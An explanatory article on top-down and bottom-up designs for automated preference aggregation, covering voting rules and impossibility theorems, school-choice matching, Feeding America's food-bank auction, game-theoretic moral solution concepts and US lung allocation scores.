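# Top-down and bottom-up designs for automated preference aggregation

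## What it means to automate the combining of preferences

Automated preference aggregation uses software to turn what many people want into one decision. The software may choose which patient receives a donated kidney, or which charity receives surplus food. Its stakeholders are the people and bodies whose preferences it should take into account, including experts consulted for their judgement. A designer is anyone who chooses the system's options, features, rules, data or model.

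Such systems can be designed top-down or bottom-up. In a top-down design, the designers write down the procedure and its priorities before they use any preference data. In a bottom-up design, they estimate the priorities from people's recorded choices or judgements and use the resulting model to decide new cases. Some designs mix the two.

Software of this general kind already helps allocate organs. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of kidney exchanges. A patient may have a willing living donor whose kidney the patient's body would reject. Two such patients can swap donors, and more complex arrangements are also possible. Algorithms determine which patients receive which kidneys.

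For each decision, the system needs a set of options and some recorded facts about them. For a kidney, the options are the patients who could receive it, and the facts might include how urgently each one needs it. For a food delivery, the options are the charities within reach, and the facts might include the length of the drive and the date of each charity's last delivery. The system also needs some record of what the stakeholders want, which can be a set of ballots on the case at hand, a file of past judgements about other cases, or a committee's written priorities. The software then scores or ranks the options and produces a single winner or an ordered list for a transplant team or a dispatcher to work from.

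Stakeholders' preferences about general priorities are more useful than their preferences about who should receive a particular item. Every patient waiting for a kidney would presumably put themselves first, so a vote among the patients over one particular kidney would settle nothing. But doctors, patients and members of the public can all hold views on how much weight a long wait should carry against a better chance of success. Charities competing for a delivery are in much the same position as the patients, while donors and drivers may care more about the length of the trip.

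### Seven ballots and two winners

A preference profile is the list of every stakeholder's ranking of the options, written ≻₁, ≻₂, …, ≻ₙ for n stakeholders. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a preference profile into one decision or one collective ranking. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* distinguishes social choice functions, which map a profile to one winning option, from social welfare functions, which map it to a full collective ranking.

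Suppose seven stakeholders in a food donation programme rank three charities, A, B and C. Three rank A first, then B, then C. Two rank B first, then C, then A. The last two rank C first, then B, then A.

The simplest aggregation rule is plurality, which counts only first places. A has three first places, and B and C have two each, so A wins. The Borda count gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0.

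| Stakeholders | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A > B > C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | B > C > A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | C > B > A | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 6 | 9 | 6 |

B wins with 9 points, and A falls to a tie for last place, even though the rankings are the same in both counts. Three people rank A first and the other four rank it last, while nobody ranks B last. Plurality counts only first choices, so the last-place rankings don't affect its result.

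Other rules also reject A, as the Borda count does. B beats A by four votes to three in a head-to-head contest and beats C by five to two, which makes B the Condorcet winner, an option that wins every such pairing. Under the single transferable vote, the option with the fewest first-choice votes drops out and its votes pass to the next choice on each ballot. B and C tie for last place here, but whichever of them drops out, the other collects its two votes and beats A by four to three. *Aggregation* uses disagreements like these to argue that choosing a rule is itself a value judgement. In the food programme, someone has to decide whether a delivery should go to the charity with the most first-choice supporters or to one that nearly everyone finds acceptable.

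### What no aggregation rule can do

Majority voting on pairs selects B here, since B wins both of its pairings, but the rule does not produce a ranking for every profile. Suppose one person ranks A > B > C, a second B > C > A and a third C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle and yield no ranking.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is general. His theorem covers any case with at least two voters and at least three options in which people may hold any ranking they like. Arrow looked for an aggregation rule that always returns a complete and consistent collective ranking and also meets these conditions:

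- if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking places it higher;
- the collective order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives);
- no single person's ranking decides the result in every case.

No rule meets them all. Plurality and the Borda count both fail on independence, as the seven ballots show. Under plurality, if the two people who rank C first move C to the bottom, leaving B above A, then B has four first places and overtakes A, although nobody has changed their view of A against B. Under the Borda count, A and C tie on 6 points in the original ballots. If the three people who rank A first swap B and C, then C leads A by 9 points to 6, although nobody has changed their view of A against C.

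Arrow's theorem therefore shows that no method of ranking three or more options from rankings alone can meet all the conditions. Majority voting meets them when there are only two options. With more options, a designer can accept weaker conditions. *Aggregation* describes a weaker form of independence, in which the choice between two options may depend on how each person orders them and how many other options each person places between them. The Borda count satisfies this condition because that information determines the difference in Borda points between the two options.

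A second theorem concerns strategyproof procedures, in which no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. Plurality is not strategyproof. In the seven-person example, the two people who rank C first can see that A, their last choice, will win. If both name B instead, B wins by four to three. If only one of them switches, B ties with A, and that person prefers a tie settled by lot to a certain win for A.

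Voters can manipulate the Borda count in a different way. Suppose four people rank A > B > C and three rank B > A > C. If everyone votes honestly, A gets 11 points and B gets 10. If two of B's supporters falsely rank A last, A drops to 9 and B wins.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that choosing a different voting rule does not remove the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance, where people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. Every such rule either always gives one fixed person their way or is not strategyproof, meaning that somebody can gain by lying in at least one profile. Lying need not be common or easy, though. A would-be manipulator needs a fair idea of how the others will vote, and in the original seven-person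 Borda count no single person could have gained by lying.

Some systems escape the theorem because they don't meet its conditions. A system that draws one ballot at random and adopts its top choice is strategyproof and treats everyone alike, but the outcome depends heavily on chance. A more practical exception arises when the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their ideal, a pattern known as single-peaked preferences. Suppose seven stakeholders must decide how many points a patient should receive for each year of waiting, and the system takes the median of the figures they report. Someone whose ideal is below the median can change the result only by reporting a figure above it, which moves the result further from their ideal, so they gain nothing by misreporting.

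Both theorems still apply when aggregation is automated. Arrow's conditions still conflict when software fills in the ballots, and people who know a model will learn from their answers have a reason to distort them. *Aggregation* mentions the risk that people who label training data will do this.

### From ethical theories to stakeholders' preferences

The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" came to this subject from machine ethics, the study of how to build moral judgement into computers and robots. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) credits *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) with the field's first high-level classification, which divided approaches into top-down ones driven by theory, bottom-up ones that rely on learning, and hybrids. The idea may be slightly older, since *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers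 and robots* (Wallach, 2007) also cites a 2000 paper by Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser for it.

Wallach and his colleagues asked how a machine could tell right from wrong. In a top-down approach, as Wallach defines it, a comprehensive ethical theory determines how the whole system evaluates an action. His examples are the golden rule, utilitarianism and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. In a bottom-up approach, the system must discover the standard of good conduct through learning, development or simulated evolution. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, saw difficulties with both approaches. Philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and some would require a computer to trace an endless series of consequences. Training a machine the way a child learns morality is also a problem, they pointed out, because the process is not very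 reliable with children.

Wallach and Allen (2008) developed the distinction in their book *Moral Machines*. Engineers use the same terms in a different sense. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) explain that top-down engineering breaks a task into smaller tasks until each is simple enough to build, while bottom-up engineering starts from examples of good solutions and works back to a procedure. The two senses overlap because explicit rules suit top-down engineering and machine learning suits bottom-up engineering.

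A robot can obey Asimov's laws without asking several people what they want and reconciling their answers. Conitzer and colleagues brought the distinction between top-down and bottom-up designs closer to that problem by considering two ways to build a general framework for moral decisions by machines. The first was to extend game theory, which represents a situation as a sequence of moves with payoffs for each player. Its standard methods assume that players pursue only their own prespecified utility, so they cannot account for ideas such as betrayal. Conitzer and colleagues illustrated this with the trust game, in which one player hands over money in the hope of getting some back. The second was to collect human judgements on a set of moral dilemmas, describe each dilemma as a list of features, and train a model to judge new ones.

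The paper compares this pair with Wallach and Allen's distinction only in a parenthesis. Slides by Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and colleagues, which share the paper's title, put the comparison under the heading "Two main approaches". The two distinctions match only loosely. A game is not an ethical theory, and Conitzer and colleagues hoped to get beyond written rules made for one setting, though such rules look like the plainest top-down design. In preference aggregation, the top-down family includes both games and rule sets. A game, or mechanism, is a fixed set of permitted moves with a rule that turns the stakeholders' moves into an outcome. A rule set consists of written conditions, priorities or point scores that settle each case from its recorded features.

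The older vocabulary is still in use. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) applies it to organ allocation, and objects that a top-down designer must first choose a moral theory and then finds it too vague to program. It proposes a hybrid in which the designers supply only the morally relevant features. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) uses "hybrid" with a different emphasis, for a system that learns some of the information an ethical theory requires, such as the value of each outcome, and then applies the theory from the top down.

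### The choices every design must make

In both top-down and bottom-up designs, someone has to choose the options, the features that describe them, whose preferences count, and how the system represents and combines those preferences.

The choice of options alone can determine the result. Under plurality, the seven stakeholders choose A when B and C are both options, but A would lose to either of them in a two-way vote. A designer who drops a charity from the list because it is far away may change which of the remaining charities gets the food, even if that charity had no chance of winning.

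Relevant features are hard to choose. For allocating a kidney, Conitzer and colleagues suggest the probability of rejection and the urgency of the patient's need, then ask whether it is relevant that one candidate has made a large donation to medical research. The same difficulty arises when moral problems are represented as games. They describe a runaway train that will kill one person unless a bystander diverts it, in which case it will kill another. In a standard game, the two actions are symmetric. Many people think there is a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it, but the game doesn't represent that difference unless a designer adds a label for the passive action.

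Automating the combining of preferences also requires choosing whose preferences to use. Conitzer and colleagues list several possibilities: the values of one person or group, a vote among models of many people's values, or only the values that everyone shares. The last option gives no guidance where people disagree, though it sounds the safest.

The system can store preferences as rankings, scores, answers to paired comparisons, or moves in a game. Each is an imperfect record of what people want. *Aggregation* gives the example of doctors whose prescribing shifts over the day as they tire. A model that treats every prescription alike would learn the effects of tiredness as if they were medical judgement. People also respond differently to the same dilemma when it is worded differently. Conitzer and colleagues note that a system meant to predict human judgements would have to reproduce this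 inconsistency, while one meant to judge coherently might have to avoid it.

A bottom-up design still requires the last choice, how to combine the preferences, though this is easy to overlook because learning can seem to do the combining. Each learned model represents only one doctor's judgements. The models of seven doctors will sometimes disagree, and the system then needs an aggregation rule. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues list predicted disagreement among the concerns about machine learning and class it as a question for social choice theory. Virtual democracy, in which learned models of individuals vote on their behalf in each new case, makes the rule explicit.

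Training a single model on everyone's answers still involves choosing a rule for combining them. If the seven food stakeholders each compare A with B, A with C and B with C, they give 21 answers. B wins nine of the comparisons, and A and C win six each. These are the Borda scores from the table, because an option's Borda score is the number of such comparisons it wins across all voters. Suppose a designer fits the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model that gives each option a score, to these answers. The larger the gap between two options' scores, the more likely the higher-scoring option is to win. When every pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by their number of wins, so the designer has adopted the Borda count, perhaps without noticing.

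*Aggregation* draws the same connection for direct preference optimization, a method of training language models on people's choices between two answers. Under ideal conditions, the method favours answers according to their Borda scores. The implicit rule changes if some kinds of answer are compared more often than others, and it may also change if a different group of people does the comparing.

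Conitzer and colleagues argue that combining many people's views may cancel out individual mistakes and so do better than any one person. They are replying to critics who worry that a system trained on human judgements can never do better than human morality. Their argument is plausible for mistakes that differ from person to person, but a prejudice that most of the stakeholders share would survive the averaging.

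Top-down designs may also use many preferences. They are top-down because the designers fix the procedure and its priorities first. For example, a food programme that writes the Borda count into its rules and asks seven people to rank the charities for each delivery has a top-down design, even though it runs entirely on preferences. In a game, the stakeholders express their preferences through their moves. Software that scores kidney patients reads only the patient's record, but someone has to set the points. If a committee of doctors and patients votes on them, preferences enter when the rules are written, and the committee needs its own aggregation rule.

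## Games in which stakeholders act for themselves

The designers of a game fix the permitted moves and how those moves determine the outcome, and the stakeholders state or reveal their own preferences each time a decision is needed. The designers can therefore avoid guessing what stakeholders will want in future cases, which a committee writing rules for those cases has to do.

The case for a game is strongest when stakeholders know things about their needs that others can't easily find out, and when those needs keep changing. A food bank manager knows what is in the warehouse this morning, whereas a central office doesn't and a model trained on last year's choices would have to infer it. People who change their minds can act differently next time, without waiting for anyone to revise the rules or retrain a model.

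The designer still decides a good deal. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe point out in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* that in standard allocation problems the designer also sets the goal, such as maximizing total benefit, and participants cannot change it by reporting which items they want.

A game of this kind also needs to give people a reason to reveal what they really want. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes two common ways to do this. Participants can rank the possible outcomes under a procedure that rewards honesty, as in school choice, or they can buy what they want with a currency that has no other use, as in Feeding America, the largest hunger-relief organisation in the United States.

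### Deferred acceptance, round by round

Deferred acceptance is a procedure for matching applicants to places. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published it in 1962, and New York and Boston adopted it for school places in the 2000s. Each applicant ranks the schools, and each school ranks the applicants, usually by fixed priorities such as distance from home or having a sibling at the school.

In every round, each applicant without a place applies to the highest school on their list that has not yet rejected them. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. The procedure ends when a round produces no rejections.

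Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal are applying to schools X, Y and Z, each with one place. Ana and Ben both rank X > Y > Z, and Cal ranks Y > X > Z. School X gives priority to Cal, then Ana, then Ben. School Y gives priority to Ana, then Ben, then Cal. School Z's priorities don't matter, because only one applicant ever reaches it.

| Round | New applications | Provisional places | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
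| 1 | Ana and Ben to X, Cal to Y | Ana at X, Cal at Y | Ben |
| 2 | Ben to Y | Ana at X, Ben at Y | Cal |
| 3 | Cal to X | Cal at X, Ben at Y | Ana |
| 4 | Ana to Y | Cal at X, Ana at Y | Ben |
| 5 | Ben to Z | Cal at X, Ana at Y, Ben at Z | Nobody |

No place is final until the fifth round, so students can rank schools honestly without risking a worse place. Suppose schools made final decisions in each round instead, as in the system Boston used until 2005. X would accept Ana and Y would accept Cal in the first round, which would leave Ben with Z. Ben would have done better by falsely ranking Y first, because Y gives him priority over Cal.

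Under deferred acceptance, Ben loses nothing by ranking X first, since Y replaces Cal with him in the second round. He later loses Y to Ana, who has higher priority there, but he would also lose it if he ranked Y first.

Lester Dubins and David Freedman in 1981, and Alvin Roth in 1982, proved that no applicant can get a place they truly prefer by submitting a false list, whatever the others report. A false list can change the chain of rejections, but not in a way that frees a better place for the applicant who submitted it. Some people misreport anyway. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't contradict the proof, because it covers cases in which people may rank the outcomes in any order, and here each applicant cares only about their own place.

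The guarantee protects only the side that proposes. If Ben dropped out, Ana would get X and Cal would get Y in the first round, though X ranks Cal above Ana and Y ranks Ana above Cal. X could falsely declare Ana unacceptable. She would then apply to Y and displace Cal, who would apply to X. A school system can prevent this by fixing the schools' priorities in published rules.

Deferred acceptance also has a drawback for the applicants. Ana and Cal both get their second choice and would both gain by swapping places. The procedure doesn't allow the swap, because Ben has priority over Cal at Y and would have grounds to complain if Cal went there while Ben went to Z. A designer who chooses deferred acceptance therefore puts respect for priorities ahead of giving applicants more of what they want.

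### Bidding for donated food

Feeding America distributes food from manufacturers and distributors to more than 200 regional food banks. Until 2005, staff did this under a set of rules, using a queue that ranked food banks by how much food they had received relative to their "Goal Factor", roughly the number of poor people in the area compared with the national average. Staff offered each truckload to the food bank at the top, which had four to six hours to accept it. A refusal lowered a food bank's position just as an acceptance did, because donors wanted the food off their premises and Feeding America wanted to discourage refusals.

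The queue worked as its designers intended. Prendergast, a University of Chicago economist who helped design its replacement, found that a food bank with a 1% higher Goal Factor received 1.01% more food by weight. Prendergast (2016) adds in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, an early draft of a later article, that food banks widely regarded the queue as fair, partly because its measures were transparent.

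The queue wrongly treated every pound of food as equally valuable. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of what the food banks received, and it knew little about the rest. It offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Staff also had little time to place a load elsewhere. According to Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, they could offer each load to only about ten food banks before it went back to the donor.

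A committee of food bank directors, Feeding America staff and Chicago academics spent more than a year on a new design. Some directors disliked the idea of a market. John Arnold, who ran the food bank in western Michigan, told Prendergast that he was a socialist and opposed it, though he later became one of its keenest users. Feeding America launched the result, the Choice System, in July 2005.

In the Choice System, food banks bid for truckloads with a currency called shares. Each food bank starts with a budget proportional to its Goal Factor and cannot exchange shares for real money. In the early years, about 50 truckloads were available each day. Food banks enter sealed bids before noon and 4 pm on weekdays, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid.

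At midnight the system redistributes the shares spent that day, again in proportion to Goal Factor. If food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, one with 2% of the total Goal Factor gets 200 of them, regardless of how much it spent. Food banks can save shares they don't use. When the supply of food grows from one year to the next, Feeding America increases the number of shares by the same proportion, which keeps prices steady and makes past prices a useful guide to bidding.

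Food banks can also bid as low as −2,000 shares, so they can gain shares by taking a load that nobody wants. Under the queue, staff had to pressure food banks to take such loads. Food banks cannot bid below zero for produce, which is so plentiful that its average price might otherwise have been negative on some days. A food bank with a surplus of its own can auction it and keep the shares that the winner pays.

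Unlike deferred acceptance, this auction is not strategyproof. A food bank willing to pay 3,000 shares for a load does better to bid 2,000 if it expects all other bids to be below 2,000. Prendergast argued for a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In a single such auction, bidders have no reason to understate what a load is worth to them. The rest of the committee preferred to have winners pay what they bid because that rule was clearer.

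### What changed after 2005

The bids showed how much more food banks wanted some foods than others. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of produce. Prendergast explains that food banks already had so much produce from other sources that more was worth almost nothing to them, so the low price didn't necessarily mean they disliked it. Feeding America had lacked the information to build such differences into the queue.

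Food banks then chose very different mixtures of food. Over this period, a quarter of them took less than half the weight of food the queue would have given them, while another quarter took twice what it would have given them. Prendergast calls the food banks that bought mainly cheaper foods "food poor" and compares them with those that bought more of the expensive ones. The food-poor group received 66% more of the cheaper food and 10% more of the expensive food than under the queue. They could gain on both because better-supplied food banks left many of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else.

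*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that this reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks also saved $16 million a year by choosing food that was closer.

The supply of food grew too. The 2022 article reports that donations rose by over 100 million pounds, and Prendergast's 2016 draft reports an increase from about 220 million pounds a year to nearly 350 million. About 50 million pounds of the increase came in the first seven months, on a base of about 140 million, and this timing suggests that the new system contributed. But every food bank switched at once, leaving no group on the old queue for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the growth would have happened anyway. The surplus that food banks sold to one another accounts for only about 12 million pounds a year.

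Prendergast helped design the system he evaluated, so a separate estimate is useful. Altmann used records of 26,617 auctions held between January 2014 and October 2017, including the losing bids, to estimate what each food bank wanted, and then simulated the old queue. The Choice System's advantage over the queue was equivalent to 32.7% more food. On average, 87.9% of food banks were better off under the Choice System, and none was worse off by a statistically significant amount.

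The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Altmann estimated the gain at 17.1% in an earlier version of the paper, and both estimates come from a model. In the later version, the model has to infer the warehouses' contents from the pattern of bids.

The later version also attributes about 36% of the gain to letting food banks show how strongly they want each load, and 48% to auctioning many loads at once instead of one at a time. Under the queue, a food bank didn't know when its next offer would come or what it would be, so it was about three times as willing to accept any given load. The order in which the designers presented the options therefore mattered at least as much as the bidding.

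### Protecting the small food banks

The directors' main worry was that the details of a market often favour the strong. A truckload is the same size for everyone, but a small food bank has fewer shares to spend on it, fewer people to watch the auctions and less room to store the food. The committee added several protections:

- Bids are sealed, and the food appears online at least two hours before bidding closes, so a large food bank gains nothing by having someone ready to place a last-minute bid.
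- Two or more food banks can bid together and split a load.
- Food banks with a Goal Factor below the median can borrow shares without interest, and they repay the debt with at least half of their later allocations.
- A food bank can ask a Feeding America employee to bid for it.
- A Fairness and Equity Committee of three food bank directors can grant extra shares to a food bank with needs that the formula misses.

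Small food banks relied heavily on the credit. From 2008 to 2011 it was used in about 11% of winning bids, although only around half of the food banks qualified for it. Joint bids made up between 1.2% and 2% of winning bids, and a handful of food banks made half of their purchases this way. By 2017, no food bank had delegated its bidding except while a director was on holiday, and none had ever appealed to the fairness committee.

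Prendergast takes all this as strong evidence that small food banks were not at a disadvantage. The lack of appeals is weak evidence by itself, since an overstretched food bank might not have time to appeal. It is more convincing that small food banks acquired 72% more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutritional quality, according to Prendergast's 2022 article.

That result also weakened the link between a food bank's measured need and how much food it gets. Under the queue, a food bank with 10% greater need got 10% more food by weight, but under the Choice System it gets only 4.3% more. The larger food banks tend to buy more expensive food or leave their shares unspent, and they have more food from other sources. Someone who thinks Goal Factor measures need correctly could object to the change, but defenders of the Choice System can reply that Goal Factor never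 counted the food a food bank already had.

The system was still running in much the same form in November 2025, when the US business news programme Marketplace followed Daryle Bascom, the chief operations officer of a food bank in Missouri, through a morning of bidding (*How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution*, 2025). A government shutdown had disrupted programmes that supply baby formula, and food banks across the country were short of it. Bascom won a load of snacks for 3,000 shares, but the baby formula went to a food bank in New York for 40,000 shares, more than he had in his account.

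A high bid is therefore an imperfect sign of urgent need. It also depends on the bidder's budget, and a food bank that serves a larger population gets more shares. The New York food bank may have needed the formula more than the one in Missouri, but the bids alone don't show whether it did.

Prendergast suggests that a currency worked here partly because of two unusual features of the setting. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that misses a load can wait for another. Food banks also stay in the system for years, so the shares they save keep their value. By contrast, a patient who needs one kidney soon has little use for savings.

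### Stakeholders who cannot play

Everyone who bids in the Choice System works for a food bank. The people who eat the food don't bid, and most probably don't know the auctions exist. Altmann acknowledges this by defining a food bank's needs to include both its warehouse space and its preferences on behalf of its clients. If a manager misjudges what those clients want, the auction will allocate food efficiently according to the wrong preferences.

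The same limit applies wherever the outcome depends on people's moves. An unconscious patient cannot rank treatments, and a parent who works nights may have little time to compare schools. Someone else can act for them, as Feeding America's employees can for a food bank, but then the game records the representative's view of what those people want. Only people who can take part get the main advantage of a game, which is that stakeholders speak for themselves.

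### Games as pictures of a moral problem

Designers can also use a game that nobody will play. They draw a situation as a tree, with a branch for each possible move and a payoff for each player at the end of every path. They then apply a solution concept, a general method for working out what the players will or should do.

Conitzer and colleagues' main example is the trust game. Player 1 starts with $100 and may give any part of it back to the experimenter, who triples that amount and passes it to player 2. Player 2 may then return any part of what he receives to player 1. If player 1 gives up $50, player 2 receives $150. If player 2 then returns $75, player 1 ends with $125 and player 2 with $75.

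The standard solution assumes that both players want as much money as possible for themselves, and it works backwards from the last move. Player 2 moves last, and he does best to keep everything, however much he has received. Player 1 can foresee this, so she gives nothing. She ends with $100 and he ends with nothing, although $125 for her and $75 for him would have been better for both.

In experiments, people in both roles generally give money. The game is simple, so confusion is unlikely to be the main reason. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that many people think it wrong to give nothing back to someone who has trusted them.

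Conitzer and colleagues accept that the solution can be repaired for plain altruism by adjusting the payoffs to reflect player 2's concern for player 1's welfare. But the payoffs depend only on the final outcome, while what player 2 owes also depends on how the players reached it. If player 1 had lost $50 in the street and player 2 had won $150 in a lottery, they would hold the same amounts as after a $50 transfer in the trust game, yet most people would probably say that player 2 owed player 1 less.

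Letchford, Conitzer and Jain (2008), in *An "Ethical" Game-Theoretic Solution Concept for Two-Player Perfect-Information Games*, proposed a method that makes moral judgement part of solving the game. It solves the game in the ordinary way, revises the players' preferences based on the result, and solves the game again, repeating as needed. After a revision, player 2 wants player 1 to receive at least what she could have had in the previous solution, unless that would leave player 2 with less than he would have had in that solution.

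In the trust game, the ordinary solution gives player 1 $100 and player 2 nothing. So player 2 now wants player 1 to end with at least $100, as long as he doesn't end with less than nothing. If she gives up $50, he receives $150 and can return $50, leaving them with $100 each. In general, if she gives up x dollars, he receives 3x, returns x and keeps 2x. When the method solves the game again, player 1 can expect to get back whatever she gives up.

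Player 1 gains nothing by giving money at this stage either, since she ends with $100 whatever she gives, so some further principle has to break the tie. Megiddo (2023) argues in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information* that a player who is indifferent between two outcomes can reasonably choose based on what the other players get. If player 1 breaks the tie in player 2's favour, she gives him all $100, and he receives $300 and returns $100. The first revision can explain why player 2 would return $50 after a $50 transfer, but not why he would return $75. He would need another reason to return the extra $25, perhaps a sense that they should share the profit.

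The method covers only two-player games in which both players can see everything that has happened so far. A decision about one kidney may affect dozens of patients, but Conitzer and colleagues leave games with more players or hidden information for later research.

### Doing harm and allowing it

A better solution concept cannot help if the game tree leaves out something that matters morally, such as the difference between diverting the runaway train and leaving it on its course. A reader can tell these moves apart by the labels on the branches, but the labels are not formally part of the game.

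The omission matters more when the numbers are unequal. Most people think it immoral to kill a healthy patient for organs that would save five others. In a game tree, the choice looks like one death against five, and software that only added up the payoffs would choose to kill the patient.

Conitzer and colleagues would label the passive action at every decision point. The label has no effect until a designer writes a solution concept that uses it, which requires deciding how much worse it is to cause a death than to allow one. The designer might forbid all active killing or permit it once enough lives are at stake.

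It can also be unclear which action is passive. If a hospital's software has always offered kidneys to whoever has waited longest, some people might call it passive to keep following the waiting list, while others might say that every offer is an act. They would then argue about which option counts as passive instead of who should get the kidney.

Other moral considerations would need their own additions. Conitzer and colleagues note that people's judgements also depend on intentions, rights and roles, such as the duties of a doctor. If what a player deserves follows from earlier moves in the game, a solution concept might capture it, but a criminal conviction from before the game began would have to be added to the game tree separately.

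Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, later extended the formal language further to express that a player faces a dilemma, meaning that she must consciously choose which of several statements will be true. They proved that dilemmas cannot be defined using an earlier formal notion of blameworthiness.

People who play a game themselves can take such distinctions into account when they choose their moves, whereas software that solves the game for them can use only the distinctions that the designers have built into the game tree or the solution concept.

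## Written rules and point scores

Patients waiting for a lung cannot bid for one, and many are too ill to take part in any allocation procedure. Under a rule set, patients don't have to do anything when a lung becomes available, because software applies the designers' written priorities to each patient's record.

The best argument for written rules and point scores is that people can see and dispute the priorities before anyone knows which patients they will favour. Two patients with the same recorded facts get the same treatment, whichever hospital they attend and whoever is on duty. If the priorities prove wrong, the people in charge can amend a line of the policy, and everyone can see the change. Primc (2026), in *Beyond generic principles*, argues that this openness matters more in allocation than in a patient's own decision to accept an organ, because an organ that goes to one patient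 is unavailable to all the others. She would accept less accurate predictions to get a ranking that people can explain.

Rules can also improve consistency. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a transplant committee whose guidelines put urgency first. Its members may unknowingly give too much weight to a patient's chances of survival, a mistake that software with fixed weights is less likely to make. Organ allocation policies are usually public already, so writing them as a program is a smaller step than doing the same for the priorities of an emergency doctor, who may never have put numbers on them.

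### Strict priority orders

In a strict priority order, the designers rank the criteria, and a lower criterion counts only when patients tie on all the higher ones. The United States allocated lungs this way until March 2023. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, describe how the software ranked patients for an adult donor's lungs in 2018:

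1. It sorted patients into six zones by the distance between their transplant hospital and the donor hospital. The nearest zone reached 250 nautical miles, and the next ran from 250 to 500.
2. Within each zone, it put patients aged 12 or over ahead of younger children, and patients with the donor's own blood type ahead of those with a merely compatible one.
3. Within each of the 36 resulting classes, it ranked patients aged 12 or over by their Lung Allocation Score, which ran from 0 to 100 and combined urgency with expected survival after a transplant.

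The patient at the top received the first offer, and if the transplant team declined, the offer passed to the next patient.

Anyone can follow an order like this, and its designers never have to decide how many miles are worth how much urgency. But a small difference on a higher-ranked criterion outweighs any difference on a lower one. A patient 200 miles away with a score of 50 came ahead of a patient 251 miles away with a score of 90, although the second was probably much closer to death.

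A strict order makes sense when one criterion should override the rest. For example, a kidney is no use to a patient whose body would reject it, however urgent the case. Distance is harder to defend as an absolute priority, since a lung can survive a flight of 251 miles about as well as one of 249.

### Weighted scores

In a weighted score, a strong claim on one criterion can make up for a weak claim on another. The designers put every criterion on a common scale, give each a weight, and add up the weighted values. For example, a score might give 70% of the weight to urgency and 30% to expected survival, with each measured from 0 to 1.

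| Patient | Urgency | Expected survival | Score at 70/30 | Score at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

With 70% of the weight on urgency, A scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 and B scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69, so A receives the organ. At equal weights, B leads by 0.75 to 0.65. The two patients tie when urgency has 62.5% of the weight, so people who disagree about A and B can at least see that they disagree about whether urgency deserves more than that.

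Under a strict order with urgency first, A would still win even if A's urgency were 0.61 and A had almost no chance of surviving the operation. The weighted score avoids this result, but its designers have to say how much survival is worth a given amount of urgency. They also have to choose the scales, which can matter as much as the weights.

### Logical rules with exceptions

A logical rule has a condition and a consequence that follows whenever a case meets the condition. A food programme might send each delivery to the nearest charity that has received nothing that week, with an exception for frozen food, which may go only to charities with a freezer. For a frozen delivery, the software first removes the charities without freezers, then applies the general rule to the rest. If every charity with a freezer has already had a delivery that week, the designers need a further rule, such as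 sending the load to the one that has waited longest.

In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) point out that people can read written rules and that designers can use formal verification, a kind of mathematical proof, to ensure a system follows them. In the food programme, a proof could show that frozen food never goes to a charity without a freezer, as long as the records are right. A weighted score cannot guarantee this unless the designers add a rule, because enough points on other criteria could outweigh the missing freezer.

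### The lung score in the United States

In March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets organ allocation policy in the United States, replaced the strict order for lungs with a weighted score. OPTN calls this continuous distribution because patients no longer fall into separate classes. Its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the original weights and the ones that replaced them in May 2026.

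| Component | Who gets more points | Original weight (%) | Weight since May 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | Patients likely to die within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant outcomes | Patients likely to live longer in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Candidate biology | Patients whose blood type, antibodies or height rule out many donors | 15 | 14.17 |
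| Patient access | Patients who joined the list before the age of 18, and people who have donated an organ | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency | Patients in hospitals near the donor | 10 | 15 |

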